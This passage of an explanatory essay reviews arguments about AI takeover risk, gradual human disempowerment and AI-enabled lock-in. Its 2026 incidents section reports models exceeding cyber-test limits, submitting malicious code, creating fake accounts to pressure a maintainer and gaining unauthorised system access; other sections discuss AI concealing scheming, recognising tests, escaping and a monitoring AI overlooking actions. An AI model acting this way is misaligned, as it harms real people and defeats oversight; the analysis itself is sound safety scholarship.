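Yudkowsky and Soares think that speed affects how soon people must act. They consider a fast takeoff fairly likely because smooth changes can have abrupt effects, as Yudkowsky had argued against Christiano, using the examples of the nuclear reactor and the human brain. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar threshold or how close it is, so anyone who waits until AI is slightly better than people at every mental task may find that hardly any time is left. This is an argument for acting early even if the takeoff turns out to be slow, because nobody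 can count on that in advance.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also argues that humanity faces a deadline, because two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. One careful developer therefore can't solve the problem by waiting. He treats the deadline as separate from the lack of retries, and thinks that either a deadline with unlimited safe retries or a single try with unlimited time would be a terrifying challenge by historical standards. He adds that fast gains in capability could break many of the assumptions behind alignment at once. In his account, speed makes the problem harder, but a slow takeoff would still leave only one chance.

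### Two sums

Being able to recover from failure can greatly improve the chance of success. Suppose each attempt to align a powerful AI has a 30 per cent chance of failing. With only one attempt, people succeed 70 per cent of the time. If they can recover from failures and make up to five attempts, they lose only if all five fail, which has a probability of 0.3^5, or about 0.2 per cent. They therefore succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time.

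Suppose that companies release five powerful systems in turn, each with a 10 per cent chance of a failure from which nobody recovers. Humanity survives only if all five releases go well, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. Each release is much safer than an attempt in the first example, but the overall result is far worse. Timing doesn't enter the calculation, so the probability is the same whether the releases take five months or fifty years.

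The phrase "first critical try" can hide this second problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that somebody who gets the first one right may go on to build an even more powerful AI, which must also be safe. Humanity may therefore face many critical tries and have to succeed at every one.

Both sums assume that the attempts are independent and that the chance of failure stays the same. The first also assumes that failures do no lasting damage and that one success is enough. Independence matters a great deal. Suppose instead that everyone uses the same method, and it either works every time or never works:

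| | Independent attempts | One shared method |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five recoverable attempts, each with a 30% chance of failure | 99.8% | 70% |
| Survival through five releases, each with a 10% chance of unrecoverable failure | 59% | 90% |

Repeating a bad method five times is no better than trying it once. But if the method works for the first release, it will also work for the other four, so five releases are no more dangerous than one. Real attempts probably fall between these extremes.

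A slower pace improves the odds of survival in the second calculation only if people use the time to make later releases safer. If they learned enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, the chance of surviving all five would be 82 per cent, and it would stay above 81 per cent however many releases followed. If the risk from each release stayed at 10 per cent, the chance of survival would fall to 35 per cent after ten releases and 12 per cent after twenty.

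### Irreversibility is not enough

These percentages are invented, and irreversibility alone gives no reason to think that the real ones are high. Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water. This is a critical try, because the water might contain a deadly poison and the drinker could not learn from the mistake. Hardly anyone worries about this, because poison is so unlikely.

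Carlsmith therefore separates three claims that the phrase "first critical try" combines: that people must get something right the first time, that they can't learn from a failure if it happens, and that they can't learn enough from safer cases beforehand. The first two also apply to the bottle of water and to the demolition of a building, which engineers get only one chance to do. Only the third gives a reason to expect failure, and it is a claim about unpredictability. If researchers had a reliable theory of how an AI's aims change as it becomes more capable, they would still get only one chance, but they could take it with some confidence.

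*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical response to the book, also treats unpredictability as central. Its summary of the argument begins with the claim that people cannot predict what AI will do once it is much more powerful than it was in training and has many more options. The argument thus needs both unpredictability, which gives a reason to doubt that the first try will succeed, and irreversibility, which rules out another try.

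Carlsmith also doubts that any single AI will necessarily become able to overpower humanity. If people and their defences stayed strong enough relative to each new system, no single system's failure would be final. But those defences would probably rely on other powerful AI agents, which might be able to take over together. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a scheme in which superintelligences police one another must itself work the first time.

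A series of AI failures can be reversible if it happens slowly but not if it happens quickly. Suppose one AI agent escapes and starts seizing resources, and another does the same without coordinating with the first. People may be unable to deal with both if the escapes are a few days apart, but if they are six months apart, people have time to contain the first and regain full control before the second. More time between failures doesn't help against a single AI that could defeat everyone on its own, which is the case the book is mainly about.

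### The objection from gradual progress

Clara Collier made the best-known objection in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the book for *Asterisk*. She argued that "one shot" depends on an unstated claim that existing AI is too different from superintelligence for anyone to learn much about superintelligence by studying it. In her view, if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, people will have more than one shot. She noted that recent progress has followed fairly predictable trends. Yudkowsky had once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there.

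Yudkowsky told Collier that his arguments didn't depend on a fast takeoff, and she disagreed. They may have been using the term differently. Collier defined a fast takeoff as progress that is both rapid and sharp, so her objection is mostly about discontinuity. Even if the argument doesn't depend on speed, as Yudkowsky said, it could still be much weaker without a sudden jump.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak made a similar objection in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He thinks the contrast between Before and After is too sharp, because there will be many generations of Bob. One will do an intern's work, later ones will manage teams, and eventually one might run a real town and then a province. For people to have only one try, every generation would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks. Barak expects failures to become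 visible and grow long before one could kill everybody. People would also have better AI to help with defence and research. He accepts that they might explain the failures away, but in that case humanity would have had many tries and failed at all of them.

Yudkowsky replied under the post that people can observe some failures and learn from them, but other failures kill the people observing them. He argued that a method must work in both cases, even if the transition from one to the other is smooth.

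Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* by comparing superintelligence to an asteroid detected too late for a second attempt at deflection. People's experience with spacecraft is highly relevant, but they still get only one shot, because the consequences of a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible. This would be true even if the asteroid resembled things they had dealt with before. Harms thinks that current alignment research is relevant but insufficient, and he agrees that a long period with weaker AI would help.

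The asteroid example is a good answer to the claim that gradual progress gives humanity more than one try, but a weaker answer to the claim that it makes the one try more likely to succeed. A space agency that had deflected twenty smaller asteroids would still have only one try at the big one, but most people would be much more confident that it would succeed.

In the discussion that followed, Collier no longer claimed that the book's argument needed a classic intelligence explosion, but she maintained that it needed a radical discontinuity to show that everyone would definitely die. She also questioned whether there is any fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. Biologists had told her that the engineered diseases in stories of AI takeover would need many slow experiments. There might be a wide range of ability in which AI outperforms human experts but still can't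 defeat humanity, and the outcome would then depend on how people responded. Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove that extinction is certain. He thinks it gives good reason to consider superintelligence extremely dangerous, which is a weaker conclusion than the one in its title.

How much researchers would learn from gradual progress depends heavily on when AI becomes able to hide its aims. One reply to Barak describes a difficult case in which an AI can reliably conceal its scheming above some level of ability, but a takeover is possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could catch and study schemers below the first level, but their methods would have to keep working until AI reached the second. Even if progress between the two were slow and perfectly smooth, every test along the way would look reassuring.

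Barak finds this unlikely, partly because an AI would have to care enough about a takeover by some later model to wait for it. Another participant suggested that an AI might instead attempt a takeover with only a 10 per cent chance of success if it expected more powerful rivals to follow. A failed attempt would be a very informative warning, but an AI with no need to hurry might not give one.

### The failures of 2026

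In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that AI models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. The exercise was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 was running without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

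In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports, and AISI found no resulting harm. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also attempted attacks.

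OpenAI has published cases of its agents misbehaving, including the July attack on Hugging Face. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after an error in an outside company's test environment connected the models to the internet. Anthropic later counted a fourth incident.

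People learned from these failures. AISI searched about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, stopped allowing internet access by default, and began adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. OpenAI paused some of its training. This is close to what Barak predicted, since the failures came well before any AI could threaten humanity, and developers and evaluators took them seriously.

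In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to investigate why the model had attacked. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

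Nobody could have studied a fatal failure in this way. Most of the remedies limited what the models could reach rather than changing what they would try to do. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI considers such limits essential because a test environment must prevent harm even if a model misbehaves. This is sensible engineering for an AI that people can still contain. The one-try argument is about an AI that they can't contain, so success with these remedies is only weak evidence against it.

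Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, which is some evidence of better behaviour, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, or they may have become better at recognising a test, which would be a small-scale version of the problem with Bob.

The incidents provide little evidence about an AI that could win. Mythos 5 failed partly because a human maintainer said no, and a much more capable system might persuade the maintainer or find a route that required nobody's consent. The incidents don't clearly favour either side, since Harms also expects visible warning signs and thinks developers are already seeing them. He fears the signs will not be alarming enough to make people change course.

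Published failures are also subject to a selection effect, because people can publish only the failures they notice. Anthropic partly addressed this by scanning its past transcripts. A first search flagged 9.2 million for closer review, which found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This is good evidence about models that leave traces of what they do. But Claude carried out the closer review, so the result also depends on how reliably Claude judges the behaviour of Anthropic's models. If a future model could hide its actions, or if the AI checking it chose to overlook them, a similar scan might miss serious incidents.

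Barak suggests studying which alignment methods keep working as models become more capable. For instance, researchers could develop a remedy on one generation of models and apply it unchanged to the next. If several remedies kept working over several generations, that would be a good reason to lower the 10 per cent in the second sum. Predicting whether they would work on an AI that could overpower everyone would still require extrapolation, but from a much better record than four months of incident reports.

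## Gradual loss of human influence

The one-try argument is about an AI that could overpower everyone, but people might also lose control of their future without any AI trying to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies, governments and individuals could keep handing work and decisions to AI because it is better or cheaper, until people can no longer influence the institutions that shape their lives. This could happen without a sudden jump in ability, a secret plan or an AI that disobeys its instructions. The paper argues that the loss could be effectively irreversible and might end in extinction.

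"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas, so an institution that harms people badly enough weakens itself. Kulveit and colleagues call the effect of this dependence implicit alignment, and think it is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI could remove the dependence, which would also weaken the deliberate controls, since a strike is no threat to an employer that doesn't need workers.

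### Economy, culture and state

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it and customers earn the money to pay for it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to other jobs. AI that can do nearly all cognitive work could do those jobs too. Companies that insisted on human supervision would lose business to companies that didn't. People would also stop training for work they expected AI to take over, making the AI harder to replace later.

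The early stages might look like success. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise while AI automates part of the economy, then collapse before automation is complete. Even after that, people might live well on investments or state benefits while controlling a shrinking share of the economy, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is nominally rich.

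Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to spread. An ideology that ruined every community that adopted it would eventually run out of followers. This limit was never strict, and many destructive ideologies lasted long enough to kill millions. AI could weaken it further by producing, spreading and consuming ideas itself. A small early example is Sydney, a moody and defensive persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and this text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, another company's model. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

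States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that links this need to the growth of public education and political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, for example, authoritarian governments invested in education, and democracy followed after two generations. Even a dictator needs police, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated police would not, and automated surveillance might stop a protest before it began. AI might also draft and interpret laws until nobody could understand them without its help. Elections could continue, but elected politicians would mostly approve what AI had prepared.

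### When one system has to repair another

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would be enough if the economy stopped serving people, because people would then need the state to support them instead. Everyone would depend on the government for an income while the government depended less on them. Other remedies have the same weakness. A state that regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation would gain power over what they know. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help only if nobody was manipulating them.

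Social systems such as the economy, government and culture can also damage one another directly. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to influence governments and public attitudes. AI companies have similar reasons to lobby against rules that would reduce their profits, which in turn pay for more lobbying.

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes a related mistake, in which each expert assumes that the solution will come from a system somebody else studies. For example, an economist might count on democracy to redistribute wealth, while a political scientist might count on prosperity to keep democracy stable.

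In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the most detailed critique of the paper, Davidson asks why three systems that start out serving people wouldn't instead help one another continue to do so. They might, if AI ended only one system's dependence on people. The paper's argument is much stronger if AI replaces people in all three at roughly the same time.

### Getting what you measure

Christiano described a similar ending in the first half of *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test which message persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but no such test shows whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to achieve, so they gradually crowd out the others. In his scenario, police reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors get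 richer on paper while advisers manipulate them into believing that their money has changed the world.

People can correct this for a while by choosing better measures and banning the worst abuses. But as the systems become more complex, the corrections also require machine trial and error, which again optimizes for something measurable. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, many people vaguely sense that something is wrong, but they are also getting richer, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether life is better or worse. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

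Christiano wrote about AI that doesn't pursue what people really want. Kulveit and colleagues think human influence could disappear even if every system followed its instructions. Neither argument depends on a fast takeoff. Christiano wrote that rapid progress would make the problem worse, but that he would be scared even if people had several years. The second half of his essay describes a more sudden ending, in which influence-seeking AI systems all fail together during a crisis.

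### The point of no return

If people lose influence slowly, it is hard to say when they have lost it. Kokotajlo proposed an answer in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The date of AI Takeover*. What matters for planning is the point of no return, which he defines as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. AI might not be in charge of anything until years later. He gives three examples:

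- A developer has a superhuman AI agent that is still confined, and nobody knows how to align it. Others will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to persuade them not to.
- Many narrow AI systems are spreading through the economy and improving much faster than safety methods. They make so much money that it is no longer politically possible to slow them down.
- AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but it has made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risks seriously.

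In the first example, only a technical breakthrough or a very quick agreement could change the outcome. In the other two, people could still change course if enough of them wanted to. These points of no return are therefore relative to a group and less final than the name suggests. For example, a frightening accident might suddenly persuade politicians whom campaigners had failed to win over. Kokotajlo also accepts that influence may fade over several years instead of vanishing in a day, and that the fading may have already begun.

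He used the same idea in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) to criticise tests based on world output, such as Christiano's. Faster growth and a point of no return might result from different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to appear. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to become cheaper than workers, and companies have to build new factories and displace established competitors. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but a political faction might pay for it. An unaligned AI might bring about a point of no return without winning power, just by helping to convince governments that the people calling for more safeguards were paranoid.

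Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. Yet world output didn't grow much faster until about 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and colonised countries eventually regained their independence. But it shows that political power can shift dramatically without an unusual change in economic growth.

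Kokotajlo accepts that the point of no return might instead come years after growth accelerates. Suppose AI doubled world output in four years, but citizens still owned most of the companies, staffed the courts and could vote out the government. The economy would have changed dramatically, but people could still reverse course. Kokotajlo therefore prefers to judge a takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, including whether small failures give warning, whether many people are worried, and whether several projects have similar capabilities.

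Gradual disempowerment raises another problem with using output as a measure. GDP counts a data centre that serves only other AI systems in the same way as a hospital, so it could grow strongly even as the economy slowly stopped serving people.

### A state that lives on AI revenue

Reversal can become more expensive, as in a hypothetical democracy that collects 100 billion dollars a year in tax. At first, most of the money comes from workers' wages and spending. Over twenty years, AI-run firms become the main source. For simplicity, the total stays the same.

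| Billions of dollars a year | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from workers' wages and spending | 80 | 45 | 5 |
| Tax from AI-run firms | 10 | 45 | 85 |
| Other revenue | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loss if all workers strike for a month | 6.7 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Loss if a quarter of AI-run firms move abroad | 2.5 | 11.3 | 21.3 |

In year 0, a general strike would cost the government nearly three times as much as losing the firms. By year 20, losing the firms would cost about fifty times as much as the strike. The constitution has not changed, but ministers have far more reason to listen to the firms than to the public.

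In year 0, reversal is easy. Parliament could limit what AI systems may own, or require human police officers and judges, with some loss of efficiency. It could also protect people's incomes. Davidson suggests that the state use AI taxes to give everyone money, and require them by law to invest it and live on the returns. Their income would then no longer depend on a new government decision every year. *Position* (2026) argues that governments must pass taxes on AI use before they lose their incentive to care for citizens. But a tax on AI can also create the dependence it is supposed to prevent, especially if the money stays in the treasury instead of becoming citizens' own property.

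By year 10, reversal is hard. Few young people have trained as engineers, tax inspectors or army officers, because everyone expected AI to do these jobs. If the government closed half of the AI-run firms, it would lose 22.5 billion dollars a year, much of which pays benefits to people who have lost their work. Neighbouring countries that kept their AI would pull ahead. A party could still win an election by promising to reverse course, but its voters would have to accept several bad years.

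By year 20, ministers and the owners of the firms could still reverse the change by sharing power, but they no longer want to because they would lose by it. Citizens who want it reversed have little to bargain with, so for them it is irreversible. Nobody in the example set out to make any particular values permanent, although a government with automated police could do so fairly easily.

Whether this counts as permanent depends on the standard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might end or permanently disempower civilisation, requires both that humans lose meaningful influence and that they never again have a realistic way to restore it, so dependence alone isn't enough. Year 10 clearly does not meet this standard. Year 20 meets it only if no later government, quarrel among the owners or pressure from abroad could give citizens another chance.

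Oil states are the closest real comparison. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government is funded largely by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. Kulveit and colleagues note that people who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and that the government can use its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position* claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is a poor description of the two Gulf states. Their governments spend heavily on citizens but give them little say, which is closer to relative disempowerment. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive oil revenue. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and a state that ran on AI might not need them.

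### Voters and resistance

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers the worry about gradual disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. This objection is strong in the early years of the example, when voters can act with little disruption, but weaker later, when a new government would face the same shortage of trained people and the same dependence on AI revenue as the old one.

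Voters might also respond to the wrong things. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future in which governments rush to provide emergency relief whenever an industry visibly collapses, but never deal with the slow decline of people's part in the economy. Most people will recognise this habit, but the scenario is not evidence that governments will behave this way.

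*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects more broadly that gradual scenarios treat society as passive, because they include feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. People who feel they are losing a freedom often fight to get it back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Countries also regulate AI in very different ways, which makes a uniform worldwide decline in human influence less likely.

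Jedlička expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls this a social singularity. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out to be false because it led people to prevent it. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* presented gradual disempowerment to a general audience, a small sign that awareness is spreading.

These examples are good evidence that people will resist, but weaker evidence that they will succeed. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He adds that a government might suppress an uprising and emerge stronger, and that humanity's escapes from past traps may be falsely reassuring, because no one would have survived a fatal trap to study it. His argument is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely and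 the course of events is harder to predict, but it doesn't show who would win.

### Would aligned AI give good advice?

Davidson thinks the argument mostly fails if researchers solve alignment. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could each ask a truthful, superhuman adviser whether they were about to lose control, and they would have every reason to act on the answer. They wouldn't need to prepare much in advance, because people can study a gradual problem as it develops and use powerful AI to help solve it. If AI were only partly aligned, millions of copies could work on improving alignment while the process was under way.

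One of the paper's co-authors replied that political leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them. Kulveit questioned whom the AI would be aligned to. A system that serves the US government as an institution doesn't necessarily serve the president, who might end up approving decisions without understanding them. He pointed to Britain, where a tax authority collects revenue in the king's name. In about the thirteenth century, its predecessors answered to a king who could set customs duties and spend the money, but today's king can do neither.

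Another commenter objected that British kings noticed they were losing their power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The monarchy is therefore a good example of formal power becoming empty, but not of this happening quietly.

In his original post, Davidson had also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, and AI companies may not want to sell a product that criticises them. Governments may prefer advice that justifies competing with their rivals. In that case, truthful AI would be possible but hardly anyone would use it, and no warning would come. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected. Still, he thinks AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that this honesty might well extend to other questions.

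*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, suggests that humans could begin to lose influence before AI replaces anyone. Workers will probably first compete with other workers who use AI. If those who rely on it heavily are more efficient but produce work that reflects human values less well, they will tend to win. Important work would then increasingly diverge from what people care about, even though a person had formally done it.

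### Does competition force the result?

Davidson also doubts that competition would transfer wealth from people to AI. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. An owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible without supervising its decisions or giving it a share of the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, and they deal with one another repeatedly, so he expects them to be able to agree on limits.

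Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Workers who lose their savings can earn more money, but people who live entirely on investments may have nothing to fall back on. Owning wealth at the start of a technological revolution doesn't guarantee keeping it either. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Another co-author argued that rivals might fail to agree because there is no obviously correct way to divide the gains from cooperation. He also expected safer AI to perform considerably worse, so companies under pressure would not use it even if they knew how to build it.

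These replies explain how someone with few assets could lose all influence much better than they explain why the last few owners would lose control of AI that does what they tell it. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It might make little difference to a citizen in year 20 of the example whether a few people or none were in charge, but reversal would be much more likely with a few people in charge, since human rulers can die, quarrel or change their minds.

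People have reversed slow harms before. The tobacco industry delayed action for decades, but many countries eventually restricted smoking, and it became much less common. Kulveit and colleagues answer that even the worst institutions of the past still relied on people, which left people with some influence, and that institutions that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI removed that reliance, earlier recoveries would be a poor guide to whether people could recover again.

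Economic usefulness can't be the only thing that protects people, because modern economies already support many who produce nothing, as a commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* pointed out. Another replied that workers care about their relatives, so this support still depends partly on people who contribute. Laws and sympathy for strangers also help protect people, but it is hard to know how long they would last if almost nobody contributed.

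### How much depends on the harm being hard to see

The argument relies on hidden harm mainly to explain why voters don't change course in the early years, when doing so would be easy. Rising wages and better public services would give them little reason to worry. The government would be coming to need them less, but no official statistics show this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring it indirectly, by reporting AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex new laws are. If governments published such figures and acted on them early, the case for irreversibility would be much weaker.

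By year 10, everyone might see the problem and still do nothing, because any country that acted alone would fall behind. Arms races likewise continue even though everyone can see them. At this stage, the argument depends on how strong competition is and how hard it would be to enforce an agreement. By year 20, the people who suffer from the harm can't do much about it, even if they see it.

People might also give up influence knowingly because they think the benefits are worth it. Davidson believes they could be right, because human leaders are often selfish and incompetent, and it might be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI that was reliably better. The loss of influence would then be irreversible but not necessarily bad, provided people were right that the AI was reliable. If they were wrong, they would find out after they had lost the means to correct the mistake.

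People may have less time to respond than the word "gradual" suggests. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* thinks the process could take between a few months and several years, which might not be long enough for statisticians to agree on what to measure. If it took several decades, voters would have many elections in which to stop it, but by the later ones, most of them would have grown up under a government run largely by AI and would have no experience of any other kind.

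## Permanent institutions run by AI

AI might let people make an arrangement permanent on purpose, whereas a gradual loss of human influence could happen without anybody intending it and leave a society that might still change. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The goal could be to keep decisions democratic, enforce a ban on certain weapons, uphold a religion or do whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. The argument requires only human-level AI, not superintelligence or a fast takeoff.

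Many rulers have wanted permanence and failed to get it. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "thousand-year" Reich after 12 years. Other regimes changed because leaders died and their successors disagreed with them, because a new technology favoured different values, or because soldiers joined a revolt. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could remove each of these causes, which would make past instability weak evidence that institutions run by AI would be unstable.

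### Storing a goal and keeping to it

Writing preserves words but very little of the writer's judgement. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think about a dilemma that a new technology has created. An institution with AGI could instead store a mind, perhaps a digital copy of a human brain or an AI that had discussed difficult cases with the founders at length. When an unclear case came up, the institution could run the stored mind and ask it.

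Digital copies need not decay, because computers can compare them and repair the differences. For example, if each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year, a computer could repair the copies by resetting them all to the majority value once a year.

| Copies | Chance of losing a given bit in one year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | About 1 in 330,000 |
| 5 | About 1 in 100 million |
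| 21 | About 1 in 3 × 10^27 |

With 21 copies, a mind of 10^15 bits would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of a single error in a billion years. Better error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with far less storage. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a meteor could destroy all of them if they were in the same building. The institution would therefore spread them around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

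Exact storage doesn't stop an AI from changing its mind, however. An AI that runs anything has to keep learning, and if its values are not cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking, what it learns might shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- The institution could often reset its AI staff to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly.
- For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and take a majority vote.
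- AI systems that had learned little since their last reset could supervise and retest those that had learned a lot.
- If researchers could read an AI's internal states, supervisors could check them for signs of disloyalty.

A majority vote among copies of the AI removes drift that is effectively random, but it doesn't help if the same argument would persuade every copy. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this might happen, but reply that a cautious institution could keep its AI away from any argument that caused trouble and settle for a decision that was certainly not disastrous, even if it wasn't the best. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change altogether. But an institution that stopped technological progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable, in one or two billion years.

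Resetting minds might also be seriously wrong if the AI systems can be harmed. That would be a reason not to build such an institution, but unscrupulous founders might not care.

The institution would also have to deal with enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, can make as many loyal AI systems as it needs, and tries to stay in power. Loyal AI would do every essential job, so nobody could bring the institution down by going on strike or refusing to shoot. It could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall a lot. Much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar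 strength or escaping into unclaimed parts of space.

A permanent institution run by AI would require somebody to solve a version of the alignment problem. This version is easier than the one in the one-try argument, because the AI only needs to be about as capable as a person and to have values close to the founders'. A dominant institution could also ban unaligned AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive without losing to competitors. If nobody solved even this version, Finnveden and colleagues would expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, not a return to ordinary politics.

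"AGI and Lock-In" claims that such institutions are feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goal they couldn't later change. The paper's claims about storage and defence are confident, but its claim about loyalty is less so, because it can't rule out every source of drift. It treats stability for millions of years on Earth as the safest claim, since a completely stagnant society could achieve it. Stability for a trillion years would also require space travel and the luck not to be disrupted by alien civilisations. Leaving aliens aside, the paper judges that this is more likely than not to be possible.

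### A more predictable future

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is one example. The probabilities are those that an extremely well-informed observer would give, one who had watched millions of similar civilisations but still couldn't foresee things like the weather.

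Ord's book *The Precipice* had instead described lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation are almost impossible to change. Applying that definition means deciding whose abilities count, which is difficult when the people or machines in charge are able to change something but were designed never to want to. Under the newer definition, this counts as lock-in if they almost certainly won't change it.

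Suppose four long-run regimes are equally likely: a world democracy, a dictatorship, a stable balance between rival blocs, and rule by misaligned AI. Then an event raises the probability of one to 97 per cent and lowers the others to 1 per cent each. The chance that an observer's best guess is wrong falls from 75 per cent to 3 per cent. In information theory, a fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Here, uncertainty falls from 2 bits to about 0.24.

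Lock-in of this kind therefore makes the distant future easier to predict, which conflicts with the strong form of Vinge's horizon. Finnveden and colleagues list a rival to their own view, that nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the next thousand years, but they think it is unlikely.

The outcome of the event can still be completely unpredictable. In the example, each regime has a 25 per cent chance of winning, so its overall probability is a quarter of 97 per cent plus three quarters of 1 per cent, which is still 25 per cent. An observer could be certain that the matter was about to be settled and have no idea which regime would win.

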